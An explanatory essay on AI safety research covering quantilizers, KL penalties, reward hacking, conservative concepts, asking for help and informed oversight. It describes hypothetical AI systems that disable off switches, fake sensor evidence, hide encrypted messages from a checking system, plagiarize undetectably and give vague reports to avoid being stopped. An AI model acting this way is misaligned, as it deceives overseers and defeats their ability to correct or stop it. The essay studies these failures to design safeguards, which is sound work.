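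*Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, recommends setting the percentage according to one's tolerance for risk. This works for making a sandwich, because ordinary plans for that nearly always succeed. For curing cancer, there may be no acceptable percentage, so quantilizers seem best suited to tasks that people can already do fairly well and want done somewhat better.

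Quantilizers can also do badly even if the distribution is a perfect record of human behaviour. Taylor showed that this happens when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. A person's choice of route to work may, through a long chain of events, save lives or end them, but over many people these effects roughly cancel out. Suppose the average harm and the average benefit are both 10. If a quantilizer chooses from the top 1 per cent of actions, its expected harm could be as high as 1,000, with no guarantee that the benefits would grow too, since its score may be unrelated to them.

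### Systems that extend themselves

A mild system can stop being mild if it is free to change itself or build other systems. A satisficer whose threshold is 1,234,567 paper clips can meet it by building a maximizer, which is very likely to make that many. In its announcement, MIRI acknowledges this obvious objection to satisficing but suggests that quantilizing may avoid it. A quantilizer will rarely hand the job to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution.

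How well a quantilizer limits optimization depends on whose behaviour its distribution describes. People rarely build a maximizer to make a sandwich, but programmers routinely write software that searches for the best solution. If 1 in 50 ordinary plans for a programming task involves running a powerful optimizer, and those plans score best, they fill the entire top 1 per cent. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1 per cent will then always choose one, and nothing limits how hard that optimizer works.

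Taylor and colleagues thought that research on their eighth topic could help here. If a system had no inclination to modify itself or outsource its computation, designers could adjust its capabilities until its results were just good enough. Without that assurance, the system might acquire more resources when it could and then begin to maximize.

### Keeping a language model close to its base

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which resembles quantilizing. They start with a base model, which has learned to predict text written mostly by people and takes the place of the trusted distribution. They then train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and train the language model to produce answers that get high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

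The usual penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = Σ *P*(*a*) × log(*P*(*a*)/*γ*(*a*)),

where *P* is now the trained model's distribution and *γ* the base model's. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It measures how much more probable the trained model makes its answers, as an average over those answers on a logarithmic scale.

The KL penalty limits an average, so unlike a quantilizer it does not cap how much more likely each action can become. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty, which gives each answer a probability proportional to *γ*(*a*) × exp(*R*(*a*)/*β*), where *γ* is the base model's probability, *R* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose *β* is 1 and a faulty reward model gives one nonsensical answer 20 points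 more than every other answer. If the base model produces that answer one time in a million, the trained model produces it more than 99 per cent of the time. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1 per cent would produce it at most 1 time in 10,000.

The same contrast appears with the off switch. The table compares four limits on how far a system may move from its trusted distribution, each just loose enough to permit a quantilizer that takes the top 1 per cent. As before, 1 in 10,000 trusted plans disables the switch, and the robot chooses once.

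| What the designers limit | Highest possible chance that the robot disables the switch |
|---|---|
| The increase in each action's probability (quantilizer) | 1 per cent |
| The chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in probability | About 10 per cent |
| The KL divergence (4.6 nats) | About 57 per cent |
| The total probability that moves from some actions to others | About 99 per cent |

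Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved a related result about the last kind of limit, total variation distance, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Under this limit, only actions that maximize the reward become more probable, even if the trusted distribution is perfect. Cohen and colleagues consider KL divergence a better choice because it keeps anything impossible under the base model impossible.

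### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how much a KL penalty can help with a faulty reward. It models the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. How much the penalty helps depends on how often very large errors occur. They are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution than under a light-tailed one, such as a bell curve, where they are so rare that they hardly matter.

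Suppose that the base model's scores have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of scoring above some large number *t* is 1/*t*², and that the high scores are all errors. A policy can raise its average reward by at least 10 points by scoring above 1,000 in 1 per cent of cases, which makes it diverge from the base model by about 0.08 nats. Scoring above a million in one case out of 100,000 achieves the same with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy tails a policy can reach any average reward with arbitrarily little divergence, while its answers are no better than the base model's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the economist Charles Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

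A quantilizer could not use this trick, because it cannot raise the probability of extreme scores enough. But Kwa and colleagues also analysed a system that, like a quantilizer, samples from the base distribution and accepts only answers above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough and independent of the true value, the average true value of the accepted answers falls back to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises.

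In a simplified example, suppose that 1 per cent of plans are good and worth 10 points, that the rest are worth nothing, and that 1 plan in 1,000, good or bad, gets 1,000 extra points by mistake. About nine tenths of the top 1 per cent by score are then good plans, and the average true value of that group is about 9. The top 0.1 per cent consists entirely of wrongly scored plans, with an average true value of 0.1, the same as if the system had picked at random. A smaller *q* is therefore riskier and can also give worse results. The sandwich robot does not have this problem as long as its score is a probability, which can't exceed 1.

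Kwa and colleagues then tested whether real reward models give heavy-tailed rewards. They had the reward model Starling 7B-alpha score 16,000 sequences generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these 1 per cent of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. These results are reassuring about two fairly small reward models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

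Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit. In practice, however, Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's true performance starts to fall if its divergence grows too large. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on the true value, so that answers with high errors also tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

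### When the trusted distribution is itself a prediction

Cohen and colleagues also argued that a base model, which predicts what people would do, must leave some probability for things people would never do. Suppose no trusted person would ever disable the switch. The model has seen only a finite amount of behaviour, so it may still give disabling the switch a probability of 1 in 10,000. A system that stays close to the model can then sometimes disable it, even though the system's divergence from the people's behaviour is infinite. A quantilizer has the same weakness, because its bound multiplies the model's probability of 1 in 10,000 rather than the people's probability of zero.

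They proved that the problem is worst in new situations. Their idealized predictor considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives shorter programs more weight. One explanation is that people simply behave as they usually do. Another is that they do so until a certain event first happens, and then do whatever gets the highest reward. Both fit the past equally well, so the second is less likely only because it takes a longer program to describe. If the event and the reward are simple, the difference in length is small, and an agent with a moderate KL budget can wait for the event and then behave as if the second explanation were true.

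The event could be the first time that somebody tries to use the off switch. Collecting more data helps, because the data then covers more kinds of event, but the improvement is extremely slow. A quantilizer would give better protection than a KL penalty. If the predictor gave the second explanation a weight of one millionth, a system with a KL budget of 14 nats could act on it every time, while a quantilizer that made one choice from the top 1 per cent would act on it at most 1 time in 10,000.

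Since no real system can use this predictor, Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem in a language model. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, played a student and was also the base model for an agent that played the teacher. A separate model rated the sentiment of the student's replies, and the agent got more reward the more positive they were. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation instead of a penalty.

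With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the sentiment model rated as neutral, giving the agent half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After several silences, the base model also predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that occurs in one conversation out of 22,000, and the researchers doubted that real teachers respond to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often.

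Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared the transcripts and preferred the 20-nat teacher to the untrained base model in 11.3 per cent of cases, and the 10-nat teacher in 15.3 per cent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies did not fall, and with 20 nats it rose. Developers who track the average divergence per token could therefore miss a lasting change in behaviour if the divergence occurs at the start. The experiment did not test the whole theory, because the empty replies were simple for reasons unrelated to how well they scored. Cohen and colleagues describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

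One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic predictor, which considers all the explanations of the trusted people's behavior that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the predictor never overestimates how likely a trusted person is to do something. A limit on divergence from the predictor would then be at least as strict as one on divergence from the people, and a quantilizer built on the predictor could recover its original bound. But nobody yet knows a practical way to approximate such a predictor.

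### Limits on where a system ends up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a different measure of distance. They start by defining a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under some base policy, though it can be completely wrong elsewhere. In their traffic simulation, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but a system that only maximizes average speed can make commutes longer. They call it reward hacking when optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

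Developers usually measure how far a system's choices of action differ from the base model's. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use chi-squared divergence to compare how often the two end up in each situation. For example, if the sandwich robot locks the door once and otherwise behaves normally, its actions differ from ordinary behaviour for a moment. But it spends the rest of the day in a house with a locked door, and a limit on situations counts all of that time.

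They tested this in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model from human feedback. In all four settings, limits on situations led to a better true reward than limits on actions. In some, they found it hard to set a limit on actions that prevented reward hacking and still let the system improve on the base policy. None of the settings includes an operator who tries to stop the system.

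Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the system against the worst true reward that is still consistent with the correlation. Let *r* be the correlation, *G* the system's average gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, and *χ*² its chi-squared divergence from that policy. They proved that the gain in true reward is at least

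*r* × *G* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*χ*² − *G*²),

with both gains in standard deviations. If *r* is 0.6, *G* is 2 and *χ*² is 5, the true reward improves by at least 0.4. If the system moves further away for the same proxy gain, so that *χ*² is 13, the bound is −1.2 and no longer guarantees an improvement. In five environments, their method did better in the worst case than that of Laidlaw and colleagues.

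The formula also gives a rough idea of when a quantilizer is useful. If a quantilizer takes the top 1 per cent, *χ*² is 99. If the proxy scores also follow a bell curve, *G* is about 2.7, so the correlation has to be above about 0.96 before the bound guarantees any improvement on the trusted distribution. If the quantilizer takes the top half, a correlation of about 0.6 is enough.

Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers a system only if the reference policy has some chance of doing everything the system does. For other systems, the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. If the reference policy is a careful person who never touches the off switch, this condition rules out disabling the switch. If it is a language model, the condition rules out very little, because a language model gives almost every sequence of words some probability.

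## Unfamiliar cases: asking a human or erring on the safe side

A quantilizer stays close to behaviour that people trust, but it does not detect when it has misunderstood what they want. Other topics in the 2016 agenda deal with such cases, and MIRI compared two of them using a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and must decide whether to cook the cat. A robot designed for ambiguity identification detects that its training has not settled whether cats are food, and asks a person. A robot with a conservative concept of food assumes that cats are not food, because a cooking robot does less harm by recognizing too few foods than too many.

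Suppose the robot has watched its owner eat cheese and similar things from the fridge, and three rules fit everything it has seen. Food might be whatever is in the fridge, whatever people can digest, or whatever shops sell as food. The table shows how two robots would treat five items before learning anything more. The asking robot consults its owner whenever the rules disagree, and the conservative robot cooks only what all three rules count as food.

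| Item | In the fridge | People can digest it | Shops sell it as food | Asking robot | Conservative robot | Owner's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cooks it | Cooks it | Food |
| Bread on the shelf | No | Yes | Yes | Asks | Leaves it | Food |
| The cat | No | Yes | No | Asks | Leaves it | Not food |
| Batteries in the fridge | Yes | No | No | Asks | Leaves them | Not food |
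| An open tin of cat food in the fridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cooks it | Cooks it | Not food |

Neither robot cooks the cat on its own initiative. The asking robot takes up its owner's time, and the conservative robot wastes good bread. Both robots serve cat food because all three rules wrongly allow it.

### Too simple and too narrow

Taylor and colleagues illustrate conservative concepts with a system that must make screwdrivers. Its designers show it detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two sets may also admit extremely tiny screwdrivers, and the system will make those if they are cheaper. The smallest possible category contains only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the scans. The system can't copy any of them exactly, so under this definition it couldn't make any screwdrivers. Taylor and colleagues want a category between these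 extremes that would lead the system to make a fairly average screwdriver.

An Alignment Forum entry, *conservative concept*, illustrates the same choice with numbers. Suppose a person accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19 as examples of a category. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule, but it includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" includes nine numbers. "Prime numbers from 3 to 19" includes seven but is slightly more complicated, and a list of the four examples is the narrowest rule but not a simple one. A conservative learner has to trade simplicity against narrowness, and the examples do not determine how to weigh the two.

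A narrow concept is meant to exclude dangers that the designers have not listed. Suppose they show a system five burritos and five other objects and ask for a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. They could add a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the system might still allow ricin, and if they added ricin, it might still allow radioactive iodine. A system with a conservative concept would learn mainly from good burritos, none of which contain poison, and would reject all three poisons as unusual. This works only if the concept describes the burrito itself and not its image, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

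Taylor and colleagues explain why standard machine learning methods do not produce such concepts. The obvious approach is to train a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, and then make the object it most confidently calls a screwdriver. But its negative examples are ordinary objects, and searching for the highest confidence leads to objects unlike any of them. The talk that MIRI published mentions a classifier that correctly labelled an image a panda with 57 per cent confidence, then labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence after a tiny change to the image. Designers can add such cases to the training data, but people may find strange objects hard to label correctly, and the retrained classifier will still make mistakes on other strange objects.

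Another method trains two systems against each other, one to make objects and the other to distinguish them from real examples. But detecting a difference can be much easier than removing it. If the first system doesn't have the exact shades of paint used on the original screwdrivers, the second can reject everything it makes. The designers could compare objects only on a few important features, but the program that extracts those features may make bizarre objects look like good matches.

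Taylor and colleagues also suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguous positives, the rule the conservative robot follows in the table. A concept defined this way is only as good as the system's ability to find ambiguities, so the conservative robot makes the same mistake about cat food as the asking robot. Taylor and colleagues were not sure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether the examples share a single property that a theory could describe.

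Christiano (2016) doubted that the idea was useful. He thought it hopeless to expect the system to apply "burrito" to new cases as people intend. Designers might instead define a burrito as whatever some checking process would accept, given enough time. He argued that if they can actually run that process, a system that can learn the category "definitely a burrito" can already earn a high reward by making such burritos, so they need no special method. This is a good argument if the check detects everything that matters and mistakes during learning do no lasting harm, but neither condition holds for a robot that cooks for people from its first day.

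Even a narrow, conservative concept may include something dangerous, and a powerful optimizer may find it while searching for whichever member scores best by its own measure. The Alignment Forum entry therefore treats conservatism as one safeguard among several and suggests combining it with asking the user. A system could prefer plans whose steps resemble familiar ones, and flag an unusual step for the user to check when that step has a clear advantage.

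### Learning when to ask

Taylor and colleagues introduce ambiguity identification with a well-known parable in which the US army trained a network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, but it had learned to recognize the weather, because all the Soviet tanks in its pictures were in sunshine and all the American tanks were under cloud. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them a similar story from his own laboratory, where a classifier identified insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, which varied with the day the slides were prepared. An ambiguity identifier should detect that it has never seen an American tank in sunshine and ask a human about the first one it encounters.

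They thought the most relevant existing work was "Knows What It Knows" or KWIK learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined as a kind of game:

1. The designers give the learner a set of possible rules, *H*. One of them is the true rule, but the learner does not know which.
2. A case arrives. It can be any case at all, including the worst one for the learner.
3. The learner either gives an answer or outputs "I don't know".
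4. If it answers and the answer is wrong by more than a small amount *ε*, it has failed the whole game.
5. If it outputs "I don't know", it sees the correct answer, possibly with some random error.

The learner must keep its probability of failure below a chosen level *δ*, and the number of times it outputs "I don't know" below a limit that depends on *H*, *ε* and *δ*. When *H* is finite and the answers contain no errors, it can meet both limits by keeping every rule that fits the answers so far. It answers a case if all these rules agree, and otherwise asks.

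In the kitchen example, the robot starts with three rules. It asks about the bread, learns that it is food, and discards the rule about the fridge. Then it asks about the cat, learns that it is not food, and discards the rule about digestion. Only one rule remains, so the robot leaves the batteries alone without asking. Because it asks only when its rules disagree, each answer removes at least one of them. It can therefore ask at most |*H*| − 1 questions, or two in this example.

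Li and colleagues gave the example of a bar where one patron starts fights unless another, the peacemaker, is present. With 10 patrons, a learner that memorizes every possible group might have to ask about all 1,024. A learner that knows there is one troublemaker and one peacemaker has only 90 possible pairs to consider, so it asks at most 89 questions.

The guarantee can require many questions when answers vary. If an owner accepts leftovers on some days and not on others, the robot may need to learn how often she accepts them. By Li and colleagues' formula, 1/(2*ε*²) × ln(2/*δ*), 265 questions about the same leftovers are enough to estimate this to within 10 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence. Some rules take many questions to learn even when the answers are perfect. Suppose that a dish is acceptable only if it meets every condition in some unknown selection from a list of 40.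 A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can learn the rule with at most 41 of them, but one that must never make a mistake may have to ask on the order of a million questions.

### When no rule on the list is right

KWIK learning works only if the true rule is in *H*, an assumption that statisticians call realizability. In the kitchen, the true rule is "whatever shops sell as food for people", which is not among the three, and the robot cooks the cat food without asking. When the true rule is missing, Li and colleagues guarantee only that the number of questions stays within the limit, and the answers may be wrong. Taylor said in her talk that no real system's list will include the true description of the world, because a system's hypotheses have to fit inside the system.

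Adding more rules to the list helps, but efficient methods exist only for simple sets of rules. Another version of KWIK learning can handle some cases where no rule is exactly right, but the number of questions may grow exponentially with the number of features, even for simple rules. According to Taylor and colleagues, an ideal learner would detect when none of its hypotheses could describe the world well and would mark its predictions as doubtful.

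Taylor was working on a weaker assumption. Let *Q* be the probabilities that the system gives to the possible rules at the start, and *P* the probabilities it ought to have given them. She assumed that for every rule *f*,

*Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k*,

where *k* is some fixed number. The system can be badly wrong about how likely a rule is, but it cannot rule out anything that deserves serious consideration. If *k* is 1,000 and the true rule about food deserves a probability of 50 per cent, the system must give it at least 0.05 per cent. Early results suggested that a system could then do fairly well and avoid catastrophic mistakes in at least some settings. The assumption still excludes the robot with three rules, which gives the true one a probability of zero.

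*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) judges a learner by its probability of getting through every step without an irreparable error. This is the product of the probabilities for each step, so an agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding such an error at each step has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Most learning theory judges a learner by its average error instead, so a learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps does very well, even if one of those mistakes poisons somebody.

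Their agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what she would do. It can also apply what it has learned to similar situations, under the assumption that

|*μ*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *π*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *x*′‖.

Here *π*(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, *μ* is the probability that an action avoids catastrophe there, ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between two situations, and *L* is a constant. An action the mentor would take in a similar situation is therefore almost as safe as the action she would take in this one. Plaut and colleagues proved that even under this assumption, an agent in the worst case either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, their algorithm asks less and less often, and its chance of causing a catastrophe that the mentor would have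 avoided approaches zero.

This goes further than KWIK learning because it covers any class that an agent could learn if mistakes did no lasting harm. Some of those classes, such as the dishes with 40 possible conditions, can require a KWIK learner to ask exponentially many questions. But the agent still has to know a class that contains the mentor's policy, and its measure of similarity has to reflect what matters. If the robot compares tins by shape and smell, cat food is very close to tuna, and the assumption fails.

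Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to doing a task well. They describe an agent that faces two buttons, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It cannot learn which is which by experiment, but it can ask a mentor. Their agent eventually does nearly as well as its mentor and rarely needs her help, but this can take a long time. Halving the bound on its average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps when one number is enough to describe a situation, and about 4 million times as many when ten numbers are needed.

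### Models that would rather guess

Current language models are poor at judging what they know. According to *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026), they tend to make up plausible answers to questions they cannot answer, partly because of how developers score them. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model with a 5 per cent chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing scores better only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. To discourage every guess below 99 per cent, developers would have to deduct 99 points for a wrong answer. A model that is rewarded too much for declining may also begin to decline everything.

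The method in that paper gives statistical limits on how often a model answers at all and how often its answers are correct. It belongs to conformal prediction, a family of methods that Taylor and colleagues had considered in 2016 and found insufficient because they assume that new cases statistically resemble old ones and allow a steady rate of error. If a developer sets the required accuracy at 95 per cent, up to 50 answers in 1,000 can be wrong on average, and the model doesn't indicate which ones. That may be acceptable for a search engine, but not for a robot that could kill someone with one mistake.

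In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), researchers trained language models to mark questions that they could not answer. On one small model, their method made the marks much more reliable with little loss of accuracy. A rival method made no unjustified marks but lost a great deal of accuracy. Models that answered first and then marked the answer as doubtful did better on every measure than models that gave the mark first. Marking afterward works for a person reading answers on a screen, who can ignore a doubtful one, but the cooking robot's doubts about the cat are useful only before it starts cooking.

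A similar problem arises when developers train a language model to maximize the score of a reward model. The reward model is in effect a classifier for good answers, and training searches for whatever it rates most highly. One remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. Suppose three of them give a nonsensical answer 20, 3 and 1 points, and a good answer 5, 5 and 4. The nonsensical answer has a higher average (8 against about 4.7), but the good answer has a higher lowest score (4 against 1).

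Using the lowest score works like the conservative robot's rule, with reward models in place of the rules about food, and it fails in the same way. Reward models trained on the same human ratings can share a mistake, and then their agreement is no evidence that the answer is good. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic predictor also asks a person when its explanations disagree, but it too works only if one of its plausible explanations is true.

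### An action and a report

Informed oversight can deal with errors that the system does not suspect, because it gives people a better chance of noticing them. Taylor and colleagues begin with a system that learns to take actions that a person rates highly. This is safe only if the person can judge the actions, which even someone smarter than the system may be unable to do. For example, a fairly weak system that writes novels could copy an existing one and reword it just enough to defeat a text search. A reader could easily see the copying by comparing the two books, but she would first have to find the original.

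In a more extreme example, one system draws pictures of cats and another checks them for secret messages. The first system encrypts a message so that only an outside party can read it, and hides it in the least significant bits of the image, which normally look random. Without the outside party's key, the second system has no effective way to tell the message from random bits, however intelligent it is.

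Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the condition for success more precisely. Maximizing the overseer's reward *B* amounts to maximizing *U*, her true measure of value, only if *B* is an efficient estimate of *U* relative to the system. Roughly, this means that the system can't predict where the rewards will be wrong. The plagiarist can predict this well, because it knows which book it copied and the overseer doesn't.

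Christiano proposed training the system to produce both an action and a report that helps the overseer evaluate it. If the system writes a novel, the report could list the works it copied or referred to. But an honest report may lower the score for the action. Suppose a novel earns 8 points if the overseer thinks it is original and 2 if she knows it is a copy. The system then gains by reporting the copying only if an honest report earns more than 6 extra points.

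To award those points, the overseer has to recognize an honest report. She can easily check a named source by comparing the two books, but to check an empty list she has to search everything the system might have copied, which is the problem she started with. At Taylor's talk, an audience member asked whether the report would have the same faults as the story. A list of sources would also expose only plagiarism, not a hidden message, and Taylor and colleagues did not know what kind of report would be open-ended enough to reveal an offence that nobody had thought of.

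The agenda also reviewed methods for looking inside a system to see why it makes its decisions. It described these as a good first step that did not deal with a highly capable system that could manipulate its overseers or get around their checks.

Reports have become more important as developers plan to hand over more research to AI agents. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan in which agents take over the main responsibility for alignment research once they do better than people at every relevant task. The research is meant to produce an overall assessment of whether an AI system is safe. The paper argues that this assessment could be catastrophically misleading, causing researchers to believe a badly misaligned system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work. Unlike the system in the plagiarism example, which leaves out something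 it knows, an agent could report everything it knows and still mislead people if it had made a mistake that neither it nor they could recognize.

### When the owner says stop

The formal models of asking a human cover only corrections that the system starts, so they leave out shutdown, which a person starts. In KWIK learning, the learner sees the correct answer only after it outputs "I don't know". In the models with a mentor, the agent sees what the mentor would do only if it asks her. In these models, an owner who watches the robot open the cat food can't interrupt, because the robot hasn't asked her anything.

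Designers could let her interrupt by treating "stop" as an answer that the food is not acceptable. That answer contradicts all three of the robot's rules, so Li and colleagues' method would detect that none were left and that the true rule had never been on the list. The method doesn't specify what the robot should do next. Stopping would be the sensible response and come close to the 2016 idea of a system that models itself as flawed.

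A robot that allows for errors in what its owner tells it might not stop when she says to. If it is confident enough that the cat food is acceptable, it will treat her "stop" as a mistake, just as a confident robot in the off-switch game gives little weight to its owner's decision.

A conservative concept of food does not affect whether the robot obeys, and a conservative concept of a stop command would make it miss some commands. The concept would leave out strange and borderline cases, such as a neighbour shouting through the window or the owner pulling out the plug without a word. It is safer for the robot to recognize too many stop commands than too few. Designers would do better to give it a conservative concept of permission to continue, so that any unusual signal would end that permission.

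An informative report helps even if the robot is sure of itself. If it lists "one open tin, with a picture of a cat on the label" before dinner, the owner can say "stop" in time. Whether the robot obeys is a separate matter, but its motive to avoid a stop also affects what it reports. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for a finished meal and none if it is stopped. If a clear report makes the owner 90 per cent likely to stop it, and a vague one only 10 per cent likely, its expected score is 1 point with the clear report and 9 with the vague one. The designers would have to give the robot more than 8 extra points for the clear report, which they could do only if they could tell the two kinds of report apart.

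## Whether the parts add up to a system that accepts correction

A robot that benefits from avoiding shutdown has a reason to give vague reports, so informed oversight would work better if designers had already removed its motive to resist. Other topics in the 2016 agenda also depend on one another.

### How the topics depend on each other

Taylor and colleagues mention several of these links, mostly in passing:

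- A solution to ambiguity identification would supply conservative concepts.
- Conservative concepts also need environmental goals. The screwdriver example assumes complete 3D scans, and a system with only partial observations might learn a concept that fits the observations and not the objects.
- Averting instrumental incentives would make mild optimization much simpler, since the system would have no inclination to extend itself.
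- Mild optimization can back up a flawed impact measure, as in the example of the system that hides its work from bystanders.
- Impact measures need a way of asking the operator which effects are acceptable.

Shutdown also depends on environmental goals. Suppose designers reward the sandwich robot for keeping its off switch working, and check this with an indicator light. The robot can earn the reward by wiring the light to stay on. Taylor and colleagues describe the same problem with the sandwich. If the evidence for a sandwich comes from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button, the robot can put a printed photograph in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and trick the person into pressing the button.

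"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" suggests that the system compare situations by what it would observe later. Moving the camera, for example, would reveal that a photograph of a sandwich is only paper. A system that fed its own sensors a simulated world would still pass this test, so the paper adds a rule that the system's summary of the world may change only gradually. Just before entering the simulation, the system could still have looked and found no sandwich, so its summary at that moment should be far from the summary of a room with a sandwich. The rule would keep the next moment's summary far from it too. According to the paper, the idea needs more work. Without some such method, a goal of keeping the shutdown switch working may really be a goal about its indicator light.

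### The case for combining them

MIRI gave three reasons in July 2016 for pursuing all the topics at once. It hoped that a system with all the features would permit much higher confidence than a system with any one of them. It also wanted a hedge in case some problems proved unsolvable in practice, and it thought ideas that worked on one problem might work on another. Taylor and colleagues claimed more modestly that a conservative, low-impact, mildly optimizing superintelligence would be much easier to use safely than one that literally maximizes an objective function.

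Combining safeguards adds more confidence when they fail in different cases. If three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous plans and their failures are independent, only 1 dangerous plan in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same plans, 1 in 10 does. There is some reason to expect independence, because a conservative concept excludes strange results, an impact measure penalizes large changes, and mild optimization avoids extreme plans. But all three could miss a dangerous plan that has none of these features.

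### An off switch and a toaster

Suppose the robot's owner can stop it with a remote control, which signals a small receiver plugged into the only socket by the kitchen counter. She asks for a toasted sandwich, worth 1 point to the robot. The robot can unplug the receiver and plug in the toaster, or it can carry the toaster to the next room, which takes longer and lowers the robot's score by 0.01 points. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she will want to stop the robot before it finishes.

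Unplugging one device to use another is easy and ordinary, but here it disables the off switch. The robot may do this without trying to avoid shutdown, although unplugging the receiver also removes the small risk of an interruption.

A conservative concept of a sandwich does not prevent the robot from unplugging the receiver to use a toaster, because a toasted sandwich is a typical one. A preference for plans with familiar steps may not prevent it either, since people unplug things to use toasters every day.

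An impact measure is unlikely to prevent the robot from unplugging the receiver either. The variables in Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, would hardly change. Attainable utility preservation does penalize a robot for making itself harder to switch off, but a stop is so unlikely here that unplugging the receiver raises the robot's ability to pursue other goals by only about 0.1 per cent. At the default strength of 0.67, the penalty is about 0.00067 points, while unplugging the receiver saves the robot 0.01 points in time alone.

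A quantilizer's protection against a harmful action depends on how rare that action is in the trusted distribution. If 1 person in 5 would unplug whatever was in the socket, a robot that copied ordinary behaviour would do so 1 time in 5, but a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1 per cent of plans could do so every time.

Since none of the three safeguards rules out the plan, a robot with all of them may still unplug the receiver. Designers could add the receiver to the list of things that count as impacts, and for a known switch they should. But that would protect only the receiver, and the switch might also depend on a fuse or battery they hadn't considered.

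Utility indifference removes a robot's motive to prevent a stop, but not its reason to save time. An indifferent robot that would score 1 point for unplugging the receiver and 0.99 for carrying the toaster unplugs the receiver, and then has no reason to plug it back in. Indifference could even weaken another safeguard, attainable utility preservation, which protects a switch because a robot that is off cannot pursue other goals. If designers also compensated the robot for a press when they calculated its score on those goals, disabling the switch would no longer raise any score, and the penalty for disabling it would disappear.

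| The robot's safeguards | Does it unplug the receiver? | Does it restore or report a receiver that somebody else unplugged? |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative concepts, an impact measure and mild optimization | It may | No reason to |
| Utility indifference alone | Yes, to save time | No reason to |
| All four of these | It may | No reason to |
| All four, plus ambiguity identification and informed oversight | It may, but its report could alert the owner | Only if designers reward reports about more than its own actions |
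| The 2016 conditions for switching objectives, fully met | No, if the stop signal works by switching its objective | It has a reason to restore it, but none to repair other safety measures |

Ambiguity identification makes little difference because unplugging a device is acceptable in all of the robot's examples. A report helps more, but only if it mentions the receiver and the owner understands what that means.

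The last row differs from the others because one of the 2016 conditions gives the system a motive to protect the means of correcting it. However, Taylor and colleagues knew of no design that met all the conditions.

No part of the agenda ensures that a system will meet the 2015 requirement to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. An impact measure can discourage repairs. Under attainable utility preservation, for example, the robot would be penalized for plugging the receiver back in. Its owner could then stop it again, which would reduce its ability to pursue other goals, and the penalty counts losses as well as gains. The agenda also only partly covers the 2015 requirement about new systems.

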